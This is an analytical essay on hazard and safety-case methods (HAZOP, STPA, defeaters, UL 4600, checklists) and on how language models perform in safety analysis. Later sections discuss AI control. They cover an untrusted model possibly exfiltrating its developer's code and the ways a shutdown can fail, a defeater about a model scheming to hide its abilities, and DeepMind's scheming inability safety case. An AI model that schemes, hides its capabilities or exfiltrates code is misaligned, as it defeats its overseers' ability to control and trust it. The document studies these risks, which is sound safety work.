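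A person's role can also narrow the search. An expert who attends only when called can answer the team's questions but will not help it think of new deviations. A defensive design engineer may give a reason why each deviation can't happen. Feltoe therefore likes to begin by telling the team to assume the design works perfectly and then try to break it. Feltoe also goes through the effects of equipment failures before applying guidewords, so the leader can ask direct questions and the team has less abstract thinking to do.

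This is one leader's experience, and Feltoe does not count the hazards that tired teams miss. Most of the problems are infrequent, according to Feltoe, but too little time and a missing or poor design review beforehand are common. A team short of time has a particular reason to work by rote, since reciting the guidewords is the fastest way to fill in the worksheet.

### Models that fill in every cell

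A language model can apply the last guideword as thoroughly as the first. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) hypothesizes that such models suit systematic, rule-based methods like STPA because they could take over repetitive parts of the analysis and make it more consistent.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, including causes, consequences and safeguards. At that rate, a model could work through all 156,520 pairs of deviations in the earlier example of a plant with twenty nodes in about 11 days, but an engineer would still need the same 2,600 hours to check them.

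Speed matters less if most of the worksheet rows are wrong. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, Llama and Gemini the same plant drawing and prompt, and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, meaning that they made sense.

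These two figures together are alarming, because an auditor who skims a worksheet mostly judges how similar it is to other worksheets. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but even at the best validity rate, only about 13 of those would have made sense. Most of the suggested safeguards were procedures, such as telling an operator to check something, with little variety beyond that. Someone who relied on them might never consider adding a second water supply or a better relief valve.

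Tests of STPA have given similar results. In Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, ChatGPT and Gemini did the analyses by themselves. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but both models were weak at reasoning about the system as a whole. Neither built on its own earlier answers, which is a serious weakness in STPA because its later steps depend on the earlier ones. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, which covers an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, concludes that ChatGPT may be too unreliable without human intervention but could outperform human experts if people design the collaboration carefully.

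Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably find more valid scenarios if these studies were repeated. But they would still have only the drawing and whatever else the engineers gave them. If the drawing leaves out a pipe, a model could miss hazards involving that pipe, just as a human team could, and the model can't walk round the plant to check.

### Generated doubts about safety arguments

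Language models may be better suited to finding doubts than hazards, because they can read the whole argument they are challenging. In 2024, Gohar and colleagues tried an early process called CoDefeater on two systems and reported that it found both known defeaters and feasible ones that people had not foreseen. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) discusses an early test in which a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors found that its answers fully matched more than half of the existing defeaters.

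The three defeater types can also be used to prompt a language model. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo definitions of rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters and told it to examine an argument one element at a time. They used nine argument fragments, eight about the accelerator's protection system and one about air traffic control. Some prompts included one worked example (a light turns on, unless the bulb is defective), and some included background about the system. Two assessors rated the doubts the model produced from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

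| What the prompt included | Average rating | Similarity to the experts' wording (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 4.72 | 0.57 |
| Definitions and an example | 2.94 | 0.56 |
| Definitions and background | 4.00 | 0.39 |
| Definitions, example and background | 3.89 | 0.49 |

The definitions alone produced mostly unreasonable doubts, and one trivial example about a light bulb helped more than background about the real system. This fits the complaint that defeater types help a reviewer decide where to look but not imagine what could be wrong. The last column also gives reason for caution, because the doubts that looked most like the experts' were the ones the assessors found least reasonable. With only nine fragments, the differences between prompts may not mean much.

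The fragments were also a poor test of the three types. Of the 20 defeaters on the experts' list, 16 were rebutting, two undermining and two undercutting. Most described hardware breaking or signals failing to arrive, such as a loss of power to a controller. One of the two listed as undercutting was also a communication failure between subsystems. A model can do well on this list by naming equipment failures, without identifying any bad inferences.

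Graydon and Lehman of NASA make the same complaint about the field's published examples. They ask whether a search for defeaters is supposed to add to a hazard analysis or replace it. If the search mostly turns up power failures, the engineers should already have found them by other means.

### How useful 171 doubts were

The largest of these tests used two full industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the machine protection system at CERN's accelerator. Each case had several hundred elements. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, had a language model generate 171 defeaters for the two cases. The developers of the safety cases confirmed that 25% of these, about 43, were reasonable doubts or real errors.

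Reviewers also scored each defeater on how well it described the problem, its location in the argument, and why it mattered. In a talk with the same title, Viger (2025) reported that about 52% gave concrete information on all three points, and that only about 5% were so irrelevant or incoherent that nobody could repair them. One of the better defeaters was that the cruise control case did not address whether the system could cope with wrong sensor inputs. A useless one would be "there might be an unconsidered factor somewhere", which is true of every safety case.

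So about 70% of the defeaters were coherent enough to read but did not persuade the developers. The developers may have rejected some valid ones to defend their own work. But someone still had to consider about 120 unpersuasive doubts, which would take six hours at three minutes each.

Viger argues that inventing a doubt is a fairly safe error for a model to make, because it only makes engineers too cautious, while invented evidence gives them false confidence. This is a good reason to use language models to find doubts before using them to write the argument. But Viger leaves out what else the engineers could have done with six hours. Viger also assumes that a long list of doubts never reassures anyone, but a manager who hears that the team has dealt with 171 doubts may well feel reassured.

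Viger's team then asked eight practitioners to use the tool while they developed safety cases. The practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases and said the tool was especially useful as a check after a first pass. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the people and about 30% only from the model. If both figures are shares of one combined list, the people and the model both found the other 47%. The study could not show what the same eight people would have found in the same time without the model, so we can't tell whether the tool made them search less themselves.

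Ratings of a doubt's quality also depend on the reviewer. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) re-examines the scores from two of the reviewers. When rating why a doubt about the cruise control mattered, the two gave the same score for 42 of 75 defeaters. They would have agreed about as often by chance, because both gave high scores to most of the defeaters. They agreed most about where each problem lay, with agreement of 0.44 for the cruise control on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

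Rohlinger and colleagues propose to solve this with software that predicts the scores. They trained it on defeaters that the reviewers agreed on and report an average accuracy score of 0.84 out of 1. The software could quickly filter out vague doubts. But it learned from human opinions about how well a doubt was expressed, and it had no other information about whether the doubt was correct. Its consistency would be of little use if it repeatedly misjudged the same kind of doubt.

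### Problems with copying old arguments

Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and safety arguments and concluded that none had shown that the models were effective. Six of the works tested whether a model could reproduce parts of an argument, or defeaters, that people had already written. Their examples came from academic papers published before the models finished training, so a model may have repeated text from its training data. The examples were also small and left out much of what a regulator would want to see.

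Several of the tests also relied on the same source. The 58-proposition test, eight of the nine fragments, and half of Viger's study all concerned CERN's accelerator, so together they are weaker evidence than three unrelated successes would be. Using stronger models doesn't solve this problem, because the CERN argument is probably in their training data too.

Scoring a model against an old list can also penalise it for raising a sound doubt that the experts missed, because that doubt counts as a mismatch. Yet finding such doubts is the most valuable thing the model could do. Viger's method is better here, because the developers judged each doubt on its merits. An even better test would be to plant errors in an unpublished safety case, as in the inspection experiments, and count how many the model finds.

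Graydon and Lehman's most important objection is that supervising a model is a different task from thinking of doubts, and nobody knows how well engineers can supervise one. The thinking is the hard part of a safety argument, and people may be tempted to do less of it when it is automated. Graydon and Lehman also ask what the models should be compared with. If a model works by learning common patterns of doubt, people might do just as well with a printed checklist of those patterns, which would be cheaper and easier to inspect.

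### The competence shadow

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models mathematically how a machine-generated list can narrow an engineer's search for hazards. The "shadow" is the set of hazards that the engineer fails to consider because of what is on the list. Suppose a company makes a robot to help old people at home. A language model lists sensible hazards, all of them mechanical failures or collisions. The engineer who reviews the list thinks of more collisions but never asks how someone with dementia will react to a warning light.

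Siddique describes four ways in which this can happen, and gives each a number for the share of the engineer's ability that survives:

- The list frames the problem, so hazards of another kind are harder to think of (0.8).
- Checking the list takes up most of the effort and leaves little for independent searching (0.3).
- The engineer doubts any finding that the machine did not also make, and drops some of them (0.7).
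- Managers see how fast the machine is and cut the time for the analysis (0.6).

Multiplied together, these come to about 0.10. Let h be the share of all hazards that an engineer would find alone, a the share that the machine finds, and s the share of the engineer's ability that survives. If the engineer reviews the machine's list, the expected share of hazards found is

a + (1 − a) × s × h

Siddique sets h at 85% and a at 65%, which gives 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or about 68%. The engineer would have found 85% alone, so the machine's help makes the analysis much worse. Siddique compares this with three other ways of working: people and machine search separately and then merge their lists, the engineer searches first and the machine looks for gaps, or the machine does only the formatting and paperwork.

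These numbers are illustrations, chosen to fit general research on how people use automation. Siddique acknowledges that none of them comes from measurements of safety engineers. The strongest study in that research is a field experiment with 758 consultants, who did 19 percentage points worse with AI on tasks beyond its abilities. It shows that such harm is possible, but the consultants were not doing hazard analysis.

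Siddique also says that the broad conclusions hold for a wide range of values. This is only partly true, because the comparison favors some ways of working. The figure for separate searches assumes three engineers, while the others assume one. The comparison also cuts the time of the engineer who reviews a list, but not of the engineer who searches first. The table below applies the same formulas to one engineer throughout, first with full time and then with 60% of it.

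| Way of working | Siddique's figure | One engineer, full time | One engineer, 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| Machine first, engineer reviews | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer and machine separately | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Engineer first, machine looks for gaps | 90% | 90% | 67% |
| Machine does only the paperwork | 84% | 84% | 50% |

If the engineer has the full time, searching first is clearly better than reviewing the machine's list. With only 60% of that time, the two are about equal, because the machine's list then supplies most of the findings. Separate searches would score even higher without the 12 points that their formula, unlike the others, subtracts for blind spots shared by people and the machine. The ranking therefore depends on the assumptions, most importantly that managers will let the engineer keep the full time.

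Under the formula, reviewing the machine's list can do harm only if the engineer alone would find more hazards than the machine, since the result can never fall below a, the machine's share. With Siddique's numbers, the machine would need to find about 84% of the hazards before reviewing its list became as good as working alone. (Siddique gives 74%, which does not follow from the formula.) But the assumption that an engineer alone finds 85% may be too high. Between them, the two English hospital teams that analysed antibiotics listed the types of only 59% of the relevant incidents that staff reported. If an engineer alone finds 59% and a machine finds 65%, the engineer does better with the machine's list, even without adding any hazards to it.

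However, the formula assumes that the engineer keeps every correct item on the machine's list and that false alarms have no effect beyond the time already counted. An engineer who receives a worksheet in which two-thirds of the scenarios make no sense may throw out some good ones too, or stop reading carefully.

I think the competence shadow probably exists, because the fault-tree experiments found something similar with a much less impressive list. Nobody knows how large it is. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers work in each of these ways while researchers record what the engineers find and how they spend their time. Researchers would need a system with known hazards to tell what share of them each engineer found.

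### Searching before reading the list

Until somebody runs those studies, the sensible default is for people to search on their own first, so that the machine's list can't influence them, and read the list afterwards. Viger's practitioners liked the tool best at that stage, and the first pass gives the team something to compare with the list. The drawback is that someone must do the slow search first, knowing they could have a finished-looking worksheet in 20 minutes.

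If the machine is given the engineer's list, it can avoid repeating what is there, but it may divide the system the same way and miss the same things. Siddique allows for this by cutting the machine's contribution by 30%, which is also a guess. Giving the machine only the drawings or the argument avoids the problem but leaves more duplicates to sort out. I would accept the duplicates for a system that could kill people.

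The same order could work for guidewords and checklists. Each member of a HAZOP team could spend ten minutes writing down what worries them about a vessel before the leader reads out the first guideword. Different reviewers of a safety argument could then take different types of doubt, as the inspection teams did with their scenarios. Neither step needs a computer or takes long compared with the rest of the study.

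People outside the team need to know which order it followed. As Siddique points out, two FMEA tables can look identical even though engineers thought hard about one and accepted a machine's suggestions in the other. A Defeater Card already has a field for the source of a doubt. The card could also record, in a few words, whether the person had seen a generated list beforehand. An assessor who found that nearly every doubt came from the machine would know to ask what the engineers had looked for themselves.

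## Prompt lists that exist for AI safety claims

People who assess AI systems can already use several prompt lists. Most help them find hazards, such as glare that blinds a car's camera. Fewer help them find doubts about an argument that a system is safe, such as whether its developers chose a test that the system was bound to fail. The hazard lists work best when a system has one job. A general-purpose language model has many, so analysts have to decide what would count as going wrong before they can use a guideword.

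### Guidewords for computer vision

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision, software that extracts information from pictures. They wanted a list that would suit any vision system, so they modelled how information gets from a scene to a program instead of working from the drawings of a particular product. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, bounces off objects and enters a camera, whose electronics turn it into data for an algorithm. In this model, a hazard is anything that causes information to be lost on the way.

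The model has 52 parameters across seven locations. The parameters of the medium, for example, include its transparency and the particles in it. Zendel and colleagues used the seven standard guidewords and added five for space and five for time, which gave 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Several people examined each location separately and then compared their findings. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts spent a year on the work. The experts produced 947 entries, more than 884 because one combination can have several meanings.

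| Location and parameter | Guideword | What happens | Why it is a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | MORE | A lamp shines more brightly than expected | The camera overexposes whatever it lights |
| Object, texture | NO | A surface is completely plain | The program has no details to match between two pictures |
| Several objects, positions | SPATIAL PERIODIC | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The program mistakes one for another |
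| Several objects, reflectance | CLOSE | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The program takes the mirrored scene for a real one |

Zendel and colleagues applied the list to stereo vision, in which a program works out distances by matching points in two pictures of the same scene. Six experts judged that 289 of the 947 entries applied to this task, then looked for those hazards in three popular sets of test pictures. They found 76 in a set of street scenes, and 57 and 34 in the other two. These counts add up to 167, so at least 122 hazards appeared in none of the sets. Many of the missing hazards involved several light sources at once, the medium or the camera's sensor. A program could therefore do well on all three sets without being tested on these hazards.

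The experts also outlined the areas where they saw a hazard, and Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo programs on the pictures. In every set, every program had a higher error rate inside the outlines than across the whole picture, by 5% to 123%. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole picture, so the small size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference. The results for the street scenes were erratic because the true distances were missing for more than half of the pixels.

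This is good evidence that the hazards on the list are real. It is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the experiment started from the list and not from the programs' errors. To test completeness, someone would have to collect the worst errors and check how many had a cause on the list, much as Suokas checked HAZOP against accident reports. Zendel et al. (2017) came a little closer in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*. With five sets of pictures and nine programs, they found that the pictures with listed hazards tended to be the difficult ones. That correlation would probably be weak if most of the difficulty came from hazards missing from the list.

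Early in their first paper, Zendel and colleagues write of creating an "exhaustive checklist", but by the end they say the list is not final and will grow as people learn from using it. It had grown to over 1,000 entries by the time of *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*.

### Systems without a fixed job

CV-HAZOP did not need a specific design because all vision programs have the same purpose. Guidewords also suit robots with a narrow job. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses the York group's software guidewords and widens the guideword "value" to cover excessive force by the robot as well as incorrect data.

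*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that HAZOP is based on the assumption that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the design intent. This is a poor assumption for a language model. Suppose someone asks a model to find the weaknesses in a company's network, and it finds them all. The model has done its job if the company asked, but the same answer could be a disaster if a criminal did. No guideword applied to the intent "answer the question correctly" will distinguish the two cases. A developer could apply guidewords to a rule such as "help only people with permission to test the network", but this would find only ways of breaking rules that somebody had already thought to write.

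Analysts can identify hazards without saying what the model is for if they start from what they want to prevent. STPA begins with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. Analysts then list the hazards that could lead to each loss and turn each hazard into a constraint. For example, "the model sends secret code outside the company" becomes "the model must not send secret code outside the company".

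Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, worked through an example in which an AI company uses a language model to help with its own research, without knowing whether it can trust the model. The main worry is that the model might send out the company's code. The control diagram includes people and teams as well as monitoring software. One of the commands on it is the order to shut the model down, and STPA's four types of unsafe control action give four ways in which this can go wrong:

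- The team in charge does not shut the model down during a theft.
- The team shuts it down when there has been no theft.
- The team shuts it down too late.
- The team keeps it shut down for too long.

Mylius then asks why a shutdown might come too late. One possible reason is that the company is rushing to finish an important project, and its security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. No component fails in this scenario, so an FMEA of the software would be unlikely to find it.

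The weak point is the list of losses, because the method does not tell analysts whose losses to include. All six losses in the example, such as lost secrets, lost productivity and fines, fall on the company. Mylius says a full analysis might add losses to others, such as harm to national security. The analysis also assumes an existing list of 18 hazards and follows only one of them in detail. If a hazard were missing from that list, the later steps might not reveal it.

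Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. This is not surprising, because the comparison is with a 2025 sketch of a safety case for the same situation, by Korbak and colleagues, which was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also recommends a more informative trial, in which one or two people at an AI company would apply STPA to a single threat, compare their findings with the hazards the company already knew about, and track the cost. In a similar trial at Google on the reliability of its services, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects and judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

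According to Mylius, the safety frameworks that some AI companies had published by 2025 mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. These frameworks concentrate on a few capabilities that could do enormous damage. Mylius accepts that a company with such specific concerns should address them before it tries to cover every hazard. That seems reasonable, provided that someone has checked how the company arrived at them.

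Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, start one step earlier, with the people a system could affect and what they value. Their example is an app that uses a language model to recommend walking trails. They identified 20 groups of people and organisations, including local businesses, and turned each group's values into losses. For instance, "personalization" became "lack of personalization". In effect, they applied the guideword NO to people's values instead of to a design. This produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. They used GPT-4o for much of the work, and analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

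Hong and colleagues say they would not otherwise have anticipated many of these hazards, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. But the 50 also include the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring the app, which is more a missing remedy than a hazard. They designed safeguards for three of the 50: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They did not design one for dangerous conditions, which could kill a walker. Hong and colleagues were only illustrating their method, but a team that has to choose three hazards from a list of 50 on a real project can easily make the same choice.

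Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, doubt that anyone can list all the risks of systems built on language models. They instead list more than 100 strategies for reducing risk, taken from engineering, medicine and other fields, such as putting several different filters in series or making the system fall back to a safe state when something odd happens. These strategies may work even against hazards that nobody has thought of. In a project to reduce a language model's false statements, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31%. That is a good result for a checklist, but it comes from one project. A list of remedies also can't show which hazards remain.

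### UL 4600 and "Did you think of that?"

Makers of self-driving vehicles have a much longer list in UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It covers the safety cases of vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The standard first appeared in April 2020, and the current third edition, from March 2023, extended it to driverless trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

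The first edition had 281 pages, mostly of things to consider. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering that it lists "all the 'Did you think of that?' things" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Each clause sets a requirement, followed by a set of "prompt elements" that can each be mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended.

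Besides hazards, the standard's prompts cover total risk and some of the evidence an author must give. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a highly recommended prompt to add up the risks of the whole vehicle, so that the author doesn't approve each risk separately and overlook the total. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the draft that went to a vote required at least two figures to support a claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough: how often it misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. An author who gave only the first figure would leave open whether the car brakes for nonexistent objects.

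A missing hazard is also a defeater, so reviewers can use these prompts too, for example to check whether a safety case deals with lightning. This makes UL 4600 closer than HAZOP to a list of ready-made defeaters, and a reviewer can use it without first knowing what is wrong.

In slides about the standard, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) call its contents "seeded hazard lists". The topics include maintenance, road and data networks, pedestrians, emergency crews, and conditions outside those the vehicle was designed for. The word "seeded" suggests that companies should add to the lists, and UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) says so directly, describing the lists as non-exhaustive and the standard's requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient". Companies also have to monitor their vehicles on the road to see whether the assumptions in the safety case hold, which gives them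 a chance to find hazards missing from the lists.

Koopman stresses that companies don't have to deal with every prompt, only those that matter for their vehicle. This keeps the work manageable, but a prompt is most valuable when a team wrongly thinks it doesn't matter. Pumfrey's rule for software guidewords, that analysts must write "N/A" instead of leaving a blank, would help, especially if they also gave a reason. An independent assessor also has to check the case. The assessor may work for the company, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm.

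Most of these prompts would be little use for a language model, though their format would transfer more easily. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) explains that the first edition's lists were for light road vehicles and that UL made no specific attempt to cover other products, though many prompts would apply to them. UL has since turned to AI products in general. DIN Media, a German seller of standards, lists a preliminary UL document on the safety of such products, UL 3115, from March 2026.

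### A checklist for claims that a model can't do harm

Researchers have published safety case templates for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote one for an inability claim about cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This has two parts, that the system would not give attackers "uplift" (extra help) with conventional attacks even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Korbak and colleagues sketched a control argument, in which the model may be capable of harm but safeguards prevent it.

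A template is a kind of prompt list because it gives an author a set of claims to support and names some of the doubts about them. The cyber template lists eight defeaters, such as the possibility that victims do not disclose serious attacks. But an author who only fills in a template will miss whatever it omits.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) provides a more general checklist of 19 questions for people writing this kind of case, each with an example of how a developer might respond.

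| Group | Number of questions | A sample question, in short | Example of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious reasoning | 4 | Do the key terms keep the same meaning throughout? | The author notices that "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than lower down |
| Future-related uncertainty | 6 | Have you considered different kinds of malicious user? | The author models insiders, organised criminals, and persistent attackers with little skill |
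| Completeness uncertainty | 3 | Do separate safety cases make compatible assumptions? | The author compares the case for the AI with cases for the infrastructure around it |
| Cognitive biases | 6 | Have you looked for evidence against the safety claim? | The author notices that a test task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one |

The last response makes sense because an inability claim gets stronger when the model fails. A developer who hopes to show that a model is harmless therefore has a reason to prefer hard tests.

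### Which questions make people look?

A useful question points people to what they should check and allows for an unfavourable answer. Some of the 19 questions do this well, but others can be answered without checking anything.

Most of the questions about fallacious reasoning are useful. A reviewer can check for changes of meaning by finding every use of "uplift" and comparing them, and will know when the check is finished. For the question about circularity, reviewers check whether any of the evaluations assumed that AI systems lack the ability in question. The exception is the question about the "planning fallacy", which asks whether the team has allowed enough time to fill the remaining gaps. This is sensible to ask when managing the project, but the answer doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

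The questions on future-related uncertainty vary in how specific they are. The one about malicious users lists insiders, organised groups and people with few resources, which gives a reviewer specific people to consider. The one headed "known unknowns" covers interactions with other technologies, so it is more specific than its heading suggests. The one about "black swan events", which are rare and extreme surprises, is whether the developer has mitigated them, with no clue about what they might be. The suggested response is to run extensive stress tests, which is equally good advice with or without the question.

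The question under "Unknown unknowns" is only whether the developer has accepted that some risks are inherently unpredictable. Any developer can quickly say yes, and neither a yes nor a no would reveal a fault in the argument. The sample response adds a plan for monitoring unforeseen risks, but a developer could answer the question truthfully without one.

All three questions on completeness concern interactions: between the AI system and its surroundings, between a local improvement and the wider system, and between one safety case and another. Comparing the assumptions of two safety cases is a specific task that people could easily neglect if different teams wrote the cases. None of the questions covers whether the lists of attackers, test tasks or kinds of harm are complete. The group on fallacious reasoning comes closest, with an example for invalid arguments in which an author adds explicit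 "completeness claims". These serve the same purpose as the sideclaims in Assurance 2.0.

The questions about cognitive biases are surprisingly good because several of them require work that other people can inspect. One is whether the author has gone beyond the risks that come to mind first, and the sample response is to include at least one threat absent from the literature. Another requires the author to compare the evaluation methods with independent baselines. The questions also cover doubts about the people behind an argument. The question about groupthink is weaker because it is only about whether the team has had a challenger, and a team can appoint one and ignore them.

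All 19 questions invite a yes or no, so a tired author can answer yes to every one, which isn't possible with a guideword prompt such as MORE FLOW. Open questions would help. For example, "Have you considered the diversity of potential malicious actors?" could become "Which malicious actor would find this claim easiest to get round, and how?" The checklist might also find more if people applied it to smaller parts of the argument. Barrett and colleagues analyse a seven-component fragment of the cyber case, and asking all 19 questions about each component would take 133 answers. That is a lot for a fragment, but many of the questions would plainly not apply.

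### Trying the checklist on eight known doubts

The eight defeaters in the cyber template provide a rough test of what the checklist's questions would find. The test is easy to pass, because Barrett and colleagues knew about these defeaters when they wrote the checklist.

Some of the defeaters clearly match one of the questions. The question about evidence against the safety claim should lead to the doubt that evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks. The question about overconfidence covers the doubt that combined scores may hide what a model can really do. The question about attackers' capabilities could raise the doubts that attackers may have data the evaluators lack and that developers have a limited view of how others enhance a model. The possibility that a model schemes to hide its abilities is harder to match to a question, but someone who asks whether the tests are reliable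 might think of it.

The other three have no clear match:

- New cyber risks may develop faster than anyone can monitor them.
- Victims may not disclose serious attacks.
- Developers have an incentive not to shut a model down.

These all concern what happens after the developer releases the model. None of the 19 questions covers whether the monitoring would work or whether the company would act on it. Mylius, who is also one of Barrett's co-authors, did identify the risk of a delayed shutdown under commercial pressure by using STPA, in which the analyst asks what would happen if each command came too late. Applying a prompt to each part of a system can reveal things that a general questionnaire misses, but it requires filling in far more cells.

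Matching questions to known doubts takes judgement, and a generous reader might find a match for all eight. The sample responses are also illustrations, so they can't show how many doubts people would find with the checklist in practice. A trial with planted faults, like the software inspection experiments, could measure this, though reviewers using the general checklist in those experiments did no better than with free reading.

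Barrett and colleagues recommend the checklist as one of several aids for the team that writes the safety case, and don't expect it to be enough by itself. The other aids include searches by language models and "pre-mortems", in which people suppose that the case has failed and look for the most likely reason. A pre-mortem may well be a better prompt than the checklist, because it gives people a failure to explain. After the team has finished, challengers from elsewhere in the company look for more defeaters, followed by outsiders.

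The idea is that challengers will be biased in the opposite direction, like opposing sides in court. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved thought the reviewers succeeded partly because they did not share the strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is encouraging, but a court gives both sides access to the evidence, while outside reviewers who see only the finished safety case are in a weaker position than the team that ran the tests.

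The checklist is also specific to inability arguments, which claim that a model can't do something dangerous. If a model becomes capable of serious cyberattacks, its developer can no longer make that argument and has to rely on safeguards or on the model's trustworthiness. Some questions, such as the one about the meaning of terms, would still apply unchanged. A control argument, which relies on safeguards, would also need questions about how those safeguards could fail. STPA's four types of unsafe control action would be a reasonable place to start.

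### Doubts about the world outside the case

Some doubts remain after a team has done all it reasonably can. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these residual doubts into three categories:

- deductiveness doubts, about whether the reasoning holds together logically
- evidential doubts, about the quality or amount of the evidence
- interior doubts, about steps that are logically valid but may not be sound in the context where people use the system

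Barrett and colleagues tentatively add a fourth, "contextual doubt", which covers outside factors that strongly affect safety but the developer can't control. They argue that the original three concentrate on the safety case itself, while the safety of an advanced AI system also depends on its surroundings and on future developments. They compare this with the operating conditions for which engineers design a vehicle. A car maker can restrict a driverless car to certain roads and weather, but the developer of a general-purpose model has much less say over what people use it for or what tools they combine it with.

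Developers can't test a model for a kind of cyberattack that nobody has invented, so the cyber template relies on monitoring after release. In Barrett and colleagues' version, the developer claims that it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. A reviewer might doubt that the monitoring would detect the attack in time. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer can accept this doubt only after estimating how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do. These estimates are hard to make because the developer can't foresee the attack, which is why it relies on monitoring in the first place. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers may have to put more emphasis on resilience, which they argue would be sufficient even against hazards that developers can't foresee.

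The new category of contextual doubts is useful as a prompt, though it is probably not logically necessary, because interior doubts already include steps that fail in the context of use. A reviewer looking for interior doubts will start with the steps on the page, while one looking for contextual doubts will ask what has to stay true outside the company for those steps to hold. In the cyber case, for example, victims have to report attacks promptly, and nobody can release a tool that makes the model much more dangerous. Gohar and colleagues' list of defeaters for drones has a contextual category for much the same reason, and its prompt can be more specific because a drone's surroundings mostly consist of weather, terrain and other aircraft.

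## How a search for doubts went on one published AI safety case

A checklist does not change what its users hope to find. Barrett and colleagues, who wrote the 19-question checklist, think the best way to find defeaters is to bring in independent challengers. In April 2026, a group of outsiders published an independent review of a Google DeepMind safety case. They numbered their doubts and attached each one to a particular claim, so readers can see fairly well where they looked.

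### Why challengers might find more

Psychologists distinguish reasoning that aims at an accurate judgement from reasoning that aims at a particular one, and Barrett and colleagues worry that developers will do the second, aiming to conclude that their model is safe. They propose that developers revise the safety case after each round of challenges. They also cite a survey in which some experts warned that safety cases without thorough external evaluation might become a "box-checking exercise".

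Bringing in challengers who want to find flaws is a good way to address the problem of motive. They can still fail to think of a flaw, so they also need something the developers lacked, such as different experience, another way of dividing up the system, or more time.

### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and it covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without the people in charge noticing, and situational awareness is the ability to understand and make use of the setting in which the model is running. In outline, the argument is:

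- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- So it could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

If stealth and situational awareness are both necessary, lacking either one is enough, so the argument is valid. To show that stealth is necessary, DeepMind compares the model with human employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people. To show that situational awareness is necessary, DeepMind cites published work as expert consensus. Its evidence that the model lacks these abilities comes from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

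### How the reviewers searched

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by a team of six. Each member spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. Some of them had not worked on safety cases before.

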